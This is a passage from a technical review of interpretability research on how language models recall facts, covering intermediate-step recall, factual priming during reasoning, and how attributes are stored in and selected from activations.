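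They used 18 tasks, including facts, arithmetic and translation, and concentrated on Llama 3 3B. For every example that the model answered correctly, both in separate steps and all at once, they applied the logit lens at each layer and noted how highly the intermediate answer ranked among all tokens. They scored it by its best reciprocal rank:

score = 1 / (best rank at any layer)

An intermediate answer that reaches first place scores 1, and one that never gets above 20th place scores 0.05.

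In 82% of the examples, the score was either at least 0.5 (first or second place) or below 0.1. When the task was to find a word's opposite and translate it into Spanish, the model nearly always went through the English opposite, as in "bogus" to "authentic" to "auténtico". When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared. Accuracy on a task was only weakly related to which pattern the model showed (r² = 0.22).

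A low score doesn't prove that the intermediate answer was absent, because the logit lens can miss it. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore patched activations between tasks. Suppose the model is finding the Spanish opposite of "bogus", and they insert an activation from a run that finds the German opposite of "philosophical" ("praktisch"). If that activation carries the intermediate word "practical" and the model uses it, the answer should move towards "práctico". Copying a finished answer can't explain such a shift, because neither run would normally produce "práctico".

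The patch inserted an activation from another run at layer 18 of 28, a depth of about 0.64. In the translation tasks, the average effect was −0.95 on the original answer and +0.20 on the answer equivalent to "práctico". The other run's answer ("praktisch") also rose, by 0.24, so the patch evidently carried more than the intermediate word. Effects were smaller for questions about the company behind a product, and smaller still where the logit lens had found no intermediate answer. In the arithmetic tasks, the patch mainly transferred the other run's final answer. The evidence that the model uses the intermediate step is therefore good for translating opposites but much weaker for facts.

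Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that models answer directly when a single shift connects the inputs to the answers:

output vector of the answer ≈ input vector of the question + t

where t is the same for every example of a task. The better this formula fitted a task, the less often the intermediate answer appeared (r² = 0.65). That figure rests on 12 tasks, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, and three of the 12 are the same task in different languages. Four other models gave similar results, between 0.61 and 0.75, but on much the same tasks.

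Birth years raise another problem because Llama 3 splits "1942" into "194" and "2", and the analysis uses only the first token of each answer. For films, the direct route may therefore give only the director's decade of birth, which a model could estimate from when the film came out. The last digit might still require knowing who the director was.

Models often fail to combine two steps even when they know both. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often a model answers each step correctly but fails when it has to do both at once. On four of the tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 39% in the 405-billion-parameter version. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which writes out its reasoning first. Some of these failures probably occur because the model can't guess the rule from ten examples, since the failure rate fell faster with model size when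 the prompt described the steps. But if models could always combine facts they know without writing out the steps, the rate should be close to zero.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that the ability to answer a question by way of another fact appears late in training. It tested models on birth years, both with one-step questions about a person and with two-step questions that require going through another person. Without background text, every model scored at least 99.1% on the one-step questions. On the two-step questions, most stayed near random guessing, and only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. The two-step route in Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore be weak evidence about smaller models, including some of those used to study related attributes.

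### A birthplace guessed from a name

A model can also answer a factual question from a cue. It may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it learned where she was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) distinguished such cases in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, all from 2023 or earlier.

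They sorted prompts by whether the prompt calls for a fact, whether the model gives the same answer to different wordings (among its top three for at least five of them), and whether a superficial cue could explain the answer. They examined the resulting four categories with causal tracing, the noise-and-restore test that Choe and colleagues also used. The table shows the prompts and results for GPT-2 XL.

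| Category | Source of the prompts | Number | Where restoring helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentences that don't continue with a name or number | 1,000 | Late layers, last token |
| Guesswork | Real entities, answers that change with the wording | 3,282 | Late layers, last token |
| Heuristics | Invented names, stable answers, one detectable cue | 8,352 | No clear peak |
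| Exact recall | Well-known facts, stable and correct answers, no detectable cue | 1,322 | Middle MLP layers, entity's last token |

Only exact recall shows a peak at the entity, the pattern earlier researchers had taken as the signature of factual memory. When Saynova and colleagues mixed the last three categories in equal parts, the average also showed this peak, although about two thirds of the prompts didn't.

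This matters for the three-step account because Geva and colleagues selected prompts only by whether the model answered correctly. Of their 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL, Saynova and colleagues judged 510 likely to rest on cues and 365 to concern facts too obscure for the model to have memorized. When they repeated the blocking experiment on their own categories, blocking the entity lowered the answer's probability by 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. The 60% drop in the original experiment lies between the figures for exact recall and guesswork, as it would if the original prompts included both.

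Blocking the entity had little effect on heuristics, even though a guess based on how a name sounds depends entirely on the name. The category also includes answers prompted by the wording alone. A model that tends to write "London" after "was born in" will do so whoever the person is. Averaging over both kinds of answer can hide the effect of the name.

Another weakness of the comparison between heuristics and exact recall is that all the heuristic prompts use invented people, whereas the exact-recall prompts use famous entities, so the two categories also differ in how familiar the entity is. For a person it knows, the model might have both a stored birthplace and a name that suggests one, and the study can't show which it would use. The exact-recall prompts also cover only 191 different facts, and Saynova and colleagues found that their filters had missed some cues.

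A guess from a name could be mediated recall if the model first represents "Korean name" and then infers "South Korea". Causal tracing doesn't test for this intermediate step. It does show that different parts of the model matter when no fact is stored, which is useful for planning experiments on related attributes, since a model could guess those from names too. For example, fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine are all in group 17, and their English names all end in "-ine", so a model could guess the group from the spelling. Using chemical symbols, as Lei and Cooper do, avoids this problem.

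### Writing related facts first

Newer models can write down related facts before they answer, which makes the intermediate step visible and easy to change. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied simple questions that need no intermediate step, such as who wrote a certain book. The questions came from two sets of 1,000, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. They used models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and ran most experiments on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

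They sampled 100 answers per question and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n samples are correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With 5 correct answers in 100, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 42%. High values of k show whether a model can reach a fact at all, even if it rarely does so.

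Reasoning raised pass@k for every model and both sets of questions. To test whether the content of the reasoning was responsible, Gekhman and colleagues replaced it with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The table shows the accuracy of a single answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the last row leaves out a few questions.

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
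| None (reasoning off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

For single answers, meaningless text produced roughly three quarters of the improvement on one set and more than four fifths on the other. One explanation is that each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers. Switching reasoning on might also help by itself, if the model had more training in that mode. But a single "Let me think." did worse than repeating the phrase, so length also matters. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased until the text reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined.

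The content of the reasoning matters more when the model has many attempts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each reasoning text and removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer. They then gave the model the remaining facts, either added to the prompt with reasoning off or in place of the original reasoning text with reasoning on. In both cases, the facts raised pass@k considerably more than meaningless text of the same length. A short list of facts recovered most of the benefit of full reasoning, and on EntityQuestions, the version with reasoning on matched full reasoning. They call this effect factual priming.

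When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". When given the list of earlier kings it had written while reasoning, it correctly answered "Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev". With filler of the same length in place of the list, it named the seventh king.

The filter removed a fact only if it linked the answer to the question, so some hints remained, such as facts that mentioned Birendra in another context. Gekhman and colleagues also tried removing every fact that mentioned the answer. The remaining facts helped less, but still clearly more than the filler. Comparing them with facts about something else, such as the kings of Bhutan, would be a stricter test. If those helped just as much, any informative text would work, regardless of its connection to Nepal.

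Answers were more often wrong when the reasoning contained a false fact. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the checked facts were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions could produce both kinds of error, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared accuracy with and without false facts within each question and fitted a line through the results. The slope was 0.84 for one dataset and 0.86 for the other, and they take a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts lower accuracy. But some of the rates come from as few as ten reasoning texts, and the resulting random error flattens the line even if false facts have no effect. Inserting a false fact into otherwise identical reasoning would be a better test.

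### Easier access or inference

The model may infer the answer from related facts, or those facts may make a stored answer easier to retrieve. Only inference would be mediated recall in the strict sense, since retrieval requires the answer to be stored already.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate the two using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a fact was stored, they turned reasoning off, gave the model the original passage up to just before the fact, and had it supply the missing piece, either by continuing the text or by answering a question. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable responses to either task were correct. To count as known, a fact had to pass the same threshold on four questions without the passage, two of which asked for it in reverse.

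GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but with reasoning off, frontier models failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. Among models trained to reason, switching reasoning on recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, compared with at most 20% of the facts that weren't stored. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly gives access to stored facts, since none of these facts needs a chain of deductions.

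Calderon and colleagues' conclusion is plausible, but their test for storage makes it hard to confirm. The passage before the missing piece is about 100 words long and contains many related facts, like the lists that Gekhman and colleagues supplied. A model might therefore infer the answer from the passage, and the fact would still count as stored. Calderon and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding answers that looked easy to guess. They also acknowledge that a model that hasn't stored a fact may lack the related facts needed to infer it, so inference would produce part of the same pattern. The best models had failed to store only about 40 to 110 facts, so their recovery rates for those facts are imprecise.

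A model's recall can improve without it writing out more related facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that reasoning raised the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions from 45.2% to 60.1%. They then trained the model by rewarding correct answers, which raised accuracy to 70.0%, while the average reasoning text grew only from 94 to 107 tokens. The trained model often stated the right answer earlier, without first working through more facts.

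### Which results show that the model uses the intermediate fact

The California swap is the best evidence of mediated recall, because changing one intermediate fact inside the model changed the answer to match. The patch between translation tasks is weaker evidence of the same kind, since it also carried over part of another answer. Factual priming shows that related facts affect recall once they are in the text, but it doesn't show that the model uses them without writing them out when reasoning is off. When Patchscopes or the logit lens detects John Lennon before the model answers "Yoko Ono", that shows only that the model represents him, not that the answer depends on that representation.

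Lei and Cooper's linear maps also show only that the information is present, and the cases above give little reason to assume that a model uses magnesium's atomic number to find its group. Texas is a useful intermediate step because texts often state its capital, just as they state that people in France speak French. The number 12 is associated with group 2 only because it is magnesium's atomic number. To get from 12 to group 2, a model would have to work out the position of element 12 in the periodic table or go back through magnesium, which the prompt has already named.

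## A small transformer that stores attributes as a sum and selects one

If a model's vector for magnesium already contains both its atomic number, 12, and its group, 2, the model doesn't need to derive the group from the atomic number. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues study a transformer small enough to check for this kind of storage. It has one layer, and every entity, relation and attribute is a single token. The input is an entity followed by a relation, such as "magnesium, period", and the output is the attribute. They prove that an entity's vector can be a sum of vectors for all its attributes, with the MLP selecting the requested one.

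### Two relations and nine coordinates

Suppose the only relations are group and period, and each answer has a code of 1s and −1s:

"2" = (1, −1, 1, −1)

"3" = (1, 1, −1, −1)

Magnesium is in group 2 and period 3. Its vector has the group code in the first four coordinates, the period code in the next four, and a 0 at the end:

magnesium = (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 0)

This is the sum of a group vector, (1, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and a period vector, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, −1, −1, 0). Each relation needs its own positions in the vector, because vanadium (group 5, period 4) and zirconium (group 4, period 5) would have the same vector if the model added the two four-number codes directly.

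The relation's vector is zero except in the ninth coordinate, which is 1 for group and 2 for period. Attention adds the two vectors together, so after a request for the period, the last token has magnesium's vector with a 2 at the end. The MLP then transforms each coordinate v in block b (1 for group, 2 for period):

output = max(0, v − p) − max(0, −v − p), where p = 2 · |request − b|

In the period block, p is 0 and the output is v. In the group block, p is 2, and since v is either 1 or −1, both terms are zero. This leaves only (1, 1, −1, −1), the code for "3". A request for the group would leave the code for "2" instead.

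The MLP contains no facts about magnesium, and it would work for any element whose vector has the same layout. Attention can also select the requested attribute. In one version of the construction, the first layer copies all the attributes to the last token, and each later layer erases half of those that remain until only the requested one is left. With 16 relations, this takes four more layers.

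### Why short vectors are enough

The theorem covers N entities and R relations, where each relation pairs the entities one-to-one with the same N attributes. It states that 6R·log₂N + 1 dimensions are enough, with a selector whose width also grows in proportion to R·log N.

Each of the R blocks must hold one of N codes. To choose an answer, the model multiplies the selected code by every attribute's code, coordinate by coordinate, and sums the products. A code of length m scores m against itself, while two random codes score 0 on average. For m = 6·log₂N, the probability that a given pair scores above ¾m or below −¾m is at most 2/N^2.4. There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one pair does so is below 1/N^0.4. This is less than 1, so there must be a set of N codes in which every pair scores between −¾m and ¾m.

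For 4,096 attributes, these codes have 72 coordinates. Twelve binary coordinates would be enough to give each attribute a distinct code, but the longer codes tolerate more error. Doubling the number of entities adds only six coordinates per relation.

### The same facts in a lookup table

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analyse the opposite arrangement. Their entity vectors are random and fixed, so they contain nothing about the attributes, and the facts are in the weights. For a single relation, the weight matrix is

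W = Σ u·eᵀ

where e is an entity's vector, u is its answer's vector and the sum runs over all the facts. Multiplying W by magnesium's vector returns magnesium's answer at full strength, plus a little noise from every other fact, because random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. More facts mean more noise, so the matrix has to grow. Nichani and colleagues prove that one layer can answer every question if the parameters in its attention or its MLP grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts, N × R.

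Storing facts as sums doesn't avoid this storage requirement. With 4,096 entities, 16 relations and 128 dimensions, the entity vectors contain 524,288 numbers for 65,536 facts, or eight numbers per fact. The facts have moved from weights that the model applies to every token into a table from which it fetches only the vectors it needs.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, measured both sides of this trade-off. They trained one-layer transformers on 45 to 49,920 random facts and searched for the smallest dimension that let the model memorize all of them. This dimension grew with the logarithm of the number of facts, and a statistical test rejected a power law. The result depends on the largest datasets, because a power law also fit acceptably up to 6,240 facts. At 49,920 facts, about 19 dimensions were enough, but the table of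 token vectors made up 99% of all parameters. The model as a whole stored about 2 bits per parameter, similar to earlier estimates for larger transformers.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) advances the lookup view with a formula for an MLP that stores F facts with about F·log F parameters, the best possible rate. This MLP works inside a transformer, and swapping in a different MLP changes the facts. In the sum construction, new entity vectors change the facts and the MLP stays the same. Since a transformer can store facts either way, only experiments can show which way a trained one uses.

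### Several steps at once

A single vector needs many more dimensions to answer questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" With R relations there are R^k possible chains of k steps, so an entity's vector needs about R^k·log N dimensions to hold all the answers. With 16 relations and four steps, that is 65,536 answers per entity. The model could instead store a lookup table of all N × R facts in each of k layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a single pass always requires some trade-off of this kind. If the model writes down each intermediate answer, one layer and about R·log N + k dimensions are enough, because writing the wife's name lets the model fetch her vector, which already contains her mother. In their experiments with up to four steps, models that wrote the intermediate answers were almost always right, while models that didn't got worse as steps and relations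 increased. The models that wrote them had also trained on every intermediate answer, which may account for part of the difference. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this result helps explain why reasoning improved recall for Gekhman and colleagues, but those were one-step questions, where writing gives no advantage in this construction.

### What training produces

Training may not find such vectors even though they provably exist, so Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 entities with 2 to 16 relations and random facts. As a control, they repeated the training with the entity vectors frozen at their random starting values, so the model had to store the facts elsewhere.

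With learned vectors, 128 dimensions were enough to memorize every fact for every number of relations tested. With frozen vectors, 16 relations required 512 dimensions. The researchers then fixed the number of relations at eight and varied the number of entities, N, from 128 to 32,768. The smallest sufficient dimension grew with the logarithm of N for learned vectors. For frozen vectors, it grew in proportion to N when the MLP's width was fixed, and to about √N when the width grew with the dimension. Both frozen results are consistent with the MLP acting as a lookup table, because its number of parameters is proportional to the dimension in the first case and to its square in the second, and so grows in proportion to the number of facts in both.

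They then fitted a linear map for each relation from an entity's vector to its attribute's vector, and tested it on other entities. The maps recovered the attributes almost perfectly in every model with enough dimensions, but did no better than chance when the entity vectors were frozen. Because the facts are random, a map can't succeed by reading a correlated attribute instead.

The same maps make it possible to swap one attribute. If W_r is the map for relation r and Δa is the difference between the new and old attribute vectors, the smallest change that should make the swap is

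δ = Δa · W_r⁺

where W_r⁺ is a pseudo-inverse. The researchers measured how often the answer for the targeted relation changed as intended (A) and how often the answers for the other relations stayed the same (C), and combined the two:

selectivity = √(A · C)

Unlike in RAVEL, a swap that does nothing scores about 0. Selectivity was high in all models with enough dimensions, though the scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried pseudo-inverses of several ranks and kept the best one for each setting. Still, every attribute can be read from the same vector, and changing one usually leaves the others alone. An attribute can therefore be readable without the model using it to compute another.

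In the final test, the researchers checked whether the selector works for facts it was not trained on. They froze the trained model, drew a new set of random facts, and used the linear maps to calculate entity vectors that should encode them. The frozen model answered many questions about the new facts correctly. An MLP that had memorized the old facts would have been right about once in 4,096 attempts, and the control models were close to chance.

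### Errors when the vectors are too short

If the vectors have too few dimensions, an entity's attributes have to share directions and interfere with each other. The selector should then sometimes return the wrong attribute of the right entity, such as magnesium's period instead of its group. The table shows how often this happened with 4,096 entities and 16 relations.

| Entity vectors | Dimensions | Correct answers | Errors that give another attribute of the same entity |
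|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 16 | 3% | 41% |
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% |
| Learned | 32 | 13% | 81% |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% |
| Learned | 64 | 99% | 70% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% |

A random wrong answer would be another attribute of the same entity 0.37% of the time. At 48 dimensions, the model gave the correct attribute an average probability of 36% and the entity's 15 other attributes a combined 34%. When the model was wrong, the correct answer typically ranked third.

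Models with learned vectors made this mistake in 84% of their errors and models with frozen vectors in 39%, when both were just under 60% correct. The pattern of errors might therefore help identify how a model stores its facts, although the models with frozen vectors also made this mistake far more often than chance. Ravfogel and colleagues compare these mix-ups to false statements by large language models but did not test the connection.

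### Reading attributes in five pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for linearly readable attributes in Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4, all released in 2024 or 2025. Their data covered 42 relations across 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. They had Anthropic's Claude compile the facts and told it to skip any entity it was unsure about.

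For each relation and layer, they trained a linear probe to turn the activation at the entity's last token into the vector that the model uses to score the first token of the answer. They tested each probe on new entities by ranking the correct token against the whole vocabulary. Averaged over the models, the mean reciprocal rank at the best layer ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people, where 1 would mean that the correct token always came first.

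For people, the score was already 0.44 at the input, before any layer had combined the parts of the name. Several of the attributes, such as gender, religion and century of birth, have only a few common answers, which makes a high score easier to reach. The rise from 0.44 to 0.69 is therefore better evidence than the 0.69 alone that the layers add attributes to the activation.

The paper places the best layers at a depth of roughly 0.5 to 0.8, but only four of the 25 combinations of model and category have their best layer in that range, and 11 have it at the very end. The curves are fairly flat in the upper layers, so small differences can decide which layer scores best.

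The results were more regular on T-REx, a set of facts that links Wikipedia text to Wikidata. The researchers tested three of the models, averaged the activations over all the tokens of the name, and kept only facts whose answer was among the model's top three predictions. The probe ranked the correct token first in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy peaked at a depth of about 0.75 in all three models and dipped slightly at the final layer. The drop at the entity's token in most relation decoders comes earlier, so an attribute can remain readable there after a decoder built from derivatives has stopped working.

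These probes don't quite show that many attributes are present at once. Each relation had its own prompts, so the readings come from a mix of no-mention prompts and matching prompts, which name the attribute before the entity. Four of the five templates for century of birth, for example, mention a century or an era before the person's name. A more direct test of the sum would be to read all of a person's attributes from a single activation, before the prompt has named any of them.

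The evidence from pretrained models is also only correlational, since the researchers didn't repeat the swaps or the transfer test on them. These models must store the facts differently, because most names are several tokens long and so have no single input vector where training could place the facts. The multi-layer paths that Hochman and colleagues found support this.

Rohweder and colleagues argue that the two forms of storage are compatible. In their view, the early and middle layers look up the entity's attributes, the resulting activation is the sum of those attributes, and the relation then selects one. This fits the three-step account of factual recall well, but it means that the lookup table stores the facts and the sum only describes how the model holds them temporarily.

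Next-word prediction can interfere with the sum. A one-layer transformer trained on the same real-world facts memorized 99.4% of a sample of its training text. Linear probes picked the right answer 71% of the time from the vectors before the layer, but only 52% after it. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that, at the entity's token, the layer has to predict the next word of the sentence, not the attribute.

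### What random facts leave out

In the main experiments, knowing one attribute of an entity gives no information about another. The model therefore explains how an activation can hold several attributes and how a relation selects one. It does not explain why related attributes, such as an element's group and atomic number, would be more closely associated than unrelated ones.

It does show how two sets of activations can match without any such association. After attention and before the selector, the last token's activation is the entity's vector plus the relation's vector. Changing the request from atomic number to group adds the same constant for every element, so a linear map between the two sets of activations would be perfect even if the attributes were random. That map would fail once the selector had removed everything except the requested attribute. The peak in the middle layers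 of Llama could arise in the same way.

Real facts have regularities that a model could use to save space. Basareh and colleagues tested this by training models on data in which the third relation always combined the first two, as "grandmother" combines "mother" and "parent". With 360 or more facts, these models needed fewer dimensions than models trained on random facts. The saving appeared only after a thorough search for good training settings, so models don't automatically use such structure.

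Learned vectors can also reflect connections that appear in no single training example. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained transformers to memorize the links in a network, one link at a time. The resulting vectors reflected how far apart two points were in the network, even if the points had never appeared together. The cause is uncertain, since a plain lookup table would have fitted the training data just as well and would sometimes have been simpler.

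Neither study tested whether changing one attribute inside the model changes a related one. The small transformer would be well suited to testing this on chemical elements. If it learned atomic number, group and period together, the swap test could show whether it stores them as separate terms in the sum or in a shared representation. If the representation is shared, changing the group would also change the atomic number.

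## Why the association weakens in later layers

In the small transformer, a selector removes every attribute except the requested one. A large model could likewise remove magnesium's group when asked for its atomic number, but the lower scores in late layers have three other possible explanations. The model may turn smoothly varying values into discrete answers. It may replace facts about magnesium with information about the wording of the next token. Or the group may stay in the activation, and the association may only look weaker because of how researchers measure it.

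Each explanation has to account for two results. Beyond a depth of about 0.6, probes read an unrequested attribute less well than a requested one, and the R² of the linear map between attributes declines after peaking in the middle layers. Lei and Cooper's preprint includes a case that is easier to interpret than their averages. They trained probes to read an element's group from prompts that requested either the group or the atomic number, two attributes with almost no linear relationship. The two probes did about equally well up to the middle layers, but in the late layers the probe for atomic-number prompts did much worse.

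### What can lower the score of a linear map

Let x be an element and r the requested attribute. The activation at "is" can then be written as a sum of three parts:

h_r(x) = s(x) + c_r + a_r(x)

The shared part, s(x), is the same whichever attribute the prompt requests, and could include general information about magnesium. The constant part, c_r, is the same for all elements, such as extra support for numbers in general. The answer part, a_r(x), depends on both the element and the requested attribute, such as support for "12".

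The constant part has no effect on R², because the map's own constant absorbs it. Suppose the other two parts lie in separate directions and the answer parts for the two requests are unrelated. A map fitted on unlimited data then predicts the shared part perfectly and the answer part not at all, so

R² = V_s / (V_s + V_a)

where V_s and V_a are the variances of the shared and answer parts across elements. As in the earlier toy example, R² falls whether the shared part shrinks or the answer part grows, so the score alone can't tell us which happened.

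### Selecting the requested attribute

Chughtai and colleagues studied selection by measuring how much each component of Pythia-2.8b contributes to the answer. The final activation is the sum of all components' outputs, so the logits are also a sum, apart from a normalization step. Multiplying a component's output by the vocabulary matrix gives its direct contribution to every logit. For attention heads, they also split this contribution by the token the head reads from.

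They applied this method to 106 prompts covering ten relations. They called a head a subject head if at least ten times as much of its contribution to the right answer came from the entity's tokens as from the relation's, and a relation head if the reverse was true. Mixed heads draw on both.

Subject heads mostly add to the shared part, because they copy the same attributes whatever the prompt requests. Relation heads mostly add to the constant part. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the main relation heads with outputs from prompts about other entities, performance did not drop on average. The MLP layers at the last token also raised the scores of many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one.

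None of this would lower the R² of a linear map. Mixed heads could lower it, because they favour the correct answer for the particular entity and so add to the answer part. In larger models, relation heads also seem to depend more on the entity, although Chughtai and colleagues call this result preliminary.

The model can add support for the right answer without erasing other information, and much of that information remains in the final logits. The table gives the ranks of some tokens in the final output, where 1 is the most likely.

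| Prompt | Correct answer | Other answers of the same type | Unrequested attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the country of | France (1) | Belgium (2), China (14) | Paris (3), Europe (13), Seine River (348) |
| The Colosseum is in the country of | Italy (1) | Albania (2), Egypt (14) | Rome (3), ancient (34), ruins (98) |
| Michael Jordan plays in the league called the | NBA (1) | NFL (10), PGA (14) | United States (7), Chicago Bulls (40) |
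| England has the capital city of | London (1) | Kuala Lumpur (36), Beijing (41) | Queen Elizabeth (220), English (237) |

"Paris" ranks third among about 50,000 tokens, although the correct answer is a country. This high rank barely affects the model's prediction. If the logit for "France" is 5 higher than the one for "Paris", the softmax makes "France" about 148 times as likely.

These ranks probably overstate how much survives. The table shows only the three highest-ranked attributes from lists that GPT-4 generated and the researchers filtered. "Paris" may also rank high because its output vector resembles the one for "France". Checking where "Paris" ranks after "The Colosseum is in the country of" would show how much of its rank depends on the Eiffel Tower. The evidence is better for less closely related attributes, such as "CBE" (a British honour), which ranked 31st when the prompt was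 about Stephen Hawking's university. The model seems to weaken unrequested attributes relative to the answer without fully erasing them.

The chemical elements can be used to test whether later layers erase everything except the requested attribute. If only the group remained after a request for magnesium's group, the atomic number would be largely lost, because beryllium, calcium and strontium are also in group 2. Across the first 50 elements, even perfect knowledge of the group explains only about 32% of the variance in atomic number. If only the atomic number remained after a request for it, "12" would still identify magnesium, so the group could be recovered in principle, though not by a linear function of the number. Complete erasure should therefore affect the two directions differently, which an average over six attribute pairs can't show.

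*Interpreting Key Mechanisms* (2024) describes selection as a replacement late in the network. Lv, Chen and Zhang gave 225 prompts about capitals to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. Attention heads first brought the country's name to the last token, where it became prominent at layer 9. At layer 10, an MLP turned the activation towards the capital. This replacement might well weaken a linear association between requests, because "France" is useful for many questions about the country and "Paris" for only a few. But the researchers traced the turn mainly to a component that was the same for every country, which would belong to the constant part and leave R² unchanged.

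Research on newer models also suggests that late updates replace earlier content. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo (2026) trained a linear formula at each layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models to predict the next token. In the first of three phases, the models build up several candidates in overlapping directions. The eventual winner ranks first at 20% of positions when this phase starts and at 35% when it ends. In the second phase, updates overwrite directions already in use and concentrate support on fewer candidates. This resembles selection, but the candidates here are possible next tokens, and an unrequested attribute such as magnesium's group need not be one of them.

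### Turning continuous values into discrete answers

An estimate of 2.3 is close to group 2, but an element's group must be a whole number. Lei and Cooper tested whether late layers make such values more discrete by comparing regression probes, which estimate a number, with classifiers, which choose one of the possible values. Both read the requested attribute from continuation prompts such as "The group of Mg is".

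In the middle layers, the regression probes did well, sometimes better than in the final layers, but the classifiers identified the right period only about 70% of the time and the right group about 60%. By the end of the network, both figures had risen to nearly 100%. For broader categories such as metal and non-metal, the classifiers did about as well in the middle layers as at the end, or better.

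A slightly imprecise representation can produce both high regression scores and mediocre classification. The groups of the first 50 elements have a standard deviation of 5.7, so an R² of 0.95 leaves errors with a standard deviation of about 1.3. If the errors are normally distributed, rounding each estimate to the nearest group is right only about a third of the time. Periods run only from 1 to 5 here, so with an R² of 0.80, rounding to the nearest period is right about 72% of the time.

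Although the classifiers improved, the regression scores for some attributes were no higher at the end than in the middle. More precise estimates should have raised both, so this combination is better evidence of sharpening than the rise in accuracy alone.

A comparison between two models suggests that the output tokens cause this change. Near the output, Llama 3.1 8B can predict "12" as one token, but Llama 2 7B has to start with "1". Probes predict the group with similar R² in both models, yet classification accuracy was above 80% in Llama 3.1 and below 40% in Llama 2. Lei and Cooper suggest that Llama 2 confuses groups that begin with the same digit. The low accuracy is consistent with this, because 32 of the first 50 elements are in groups that begin with 1, and a classifier that knew only the first digit could get at most 23 of the 50 right, or 46%. The two models also differ in their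 training data, so tokenization may not be the only cause.

Sharpening could weaken the association between attributes because it moves the elements' representations differently depending on which attribute the prompt requests. For magnesium and calcium, the model must output "2" for both when asked for the group, but "12" and "20" when asked for the atomic number. Their representations may therefore move closer together when the prompt asks for the group and farther apart when it asks for the atomic number.

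But the comparison of probes and classifiers covers only the attribute the prompt requested. It shows that the answer part changes, but doesn't show what happens to the shared part. The group could become discrete in one prompt and remain as readable as before in the other.

### Preparing the wording of the next token

The model does not always give the fact straight after the prompt. "The atomic number of Al is" calls for a number, whereas the reply to "What is the atomic number of Al?" would typically begin with "The". Lei and Cooper compared 11 templates of each kind by calculating

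ΔR² = R² for continuation prompts − R² for question prompts

The probes read the requested attribute in both cases. Between depths 0.6 and 1.0, the difference grew significantly in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and attribute, with a median Mann–Kendall τ of 0.55. The difference between matching and non-matching prompts grew significantly in 14 of the 15, with a median τ of 0.77. The gap grew more slowly in the larger models.

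Selection can't easily explain this result, because both kinds of prompt ask for the same attribute. The important difference seems to be whether the model needs the answer for the next token. But as with the gap between matching and non-matching prompts, the requested fact may just become easier to read when the answer comes next. In the preprint, Lei and Cooper describe a marked drop for question prompts about the group, especially in smaller models, which suggests that the gap is not due to continuation prompts alone.

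Preparing the same word for every element wouldn't by itself lower a probe's score, because it only adds a constant. Different templates may lead to different opening words, though, and that variation would add noise. The linear map between attributes uses a single template ending in "is", where the next word should be a value each time, so filler words such as "The" are a poor explanation for the map's decline, whatever their effect on question prompts.

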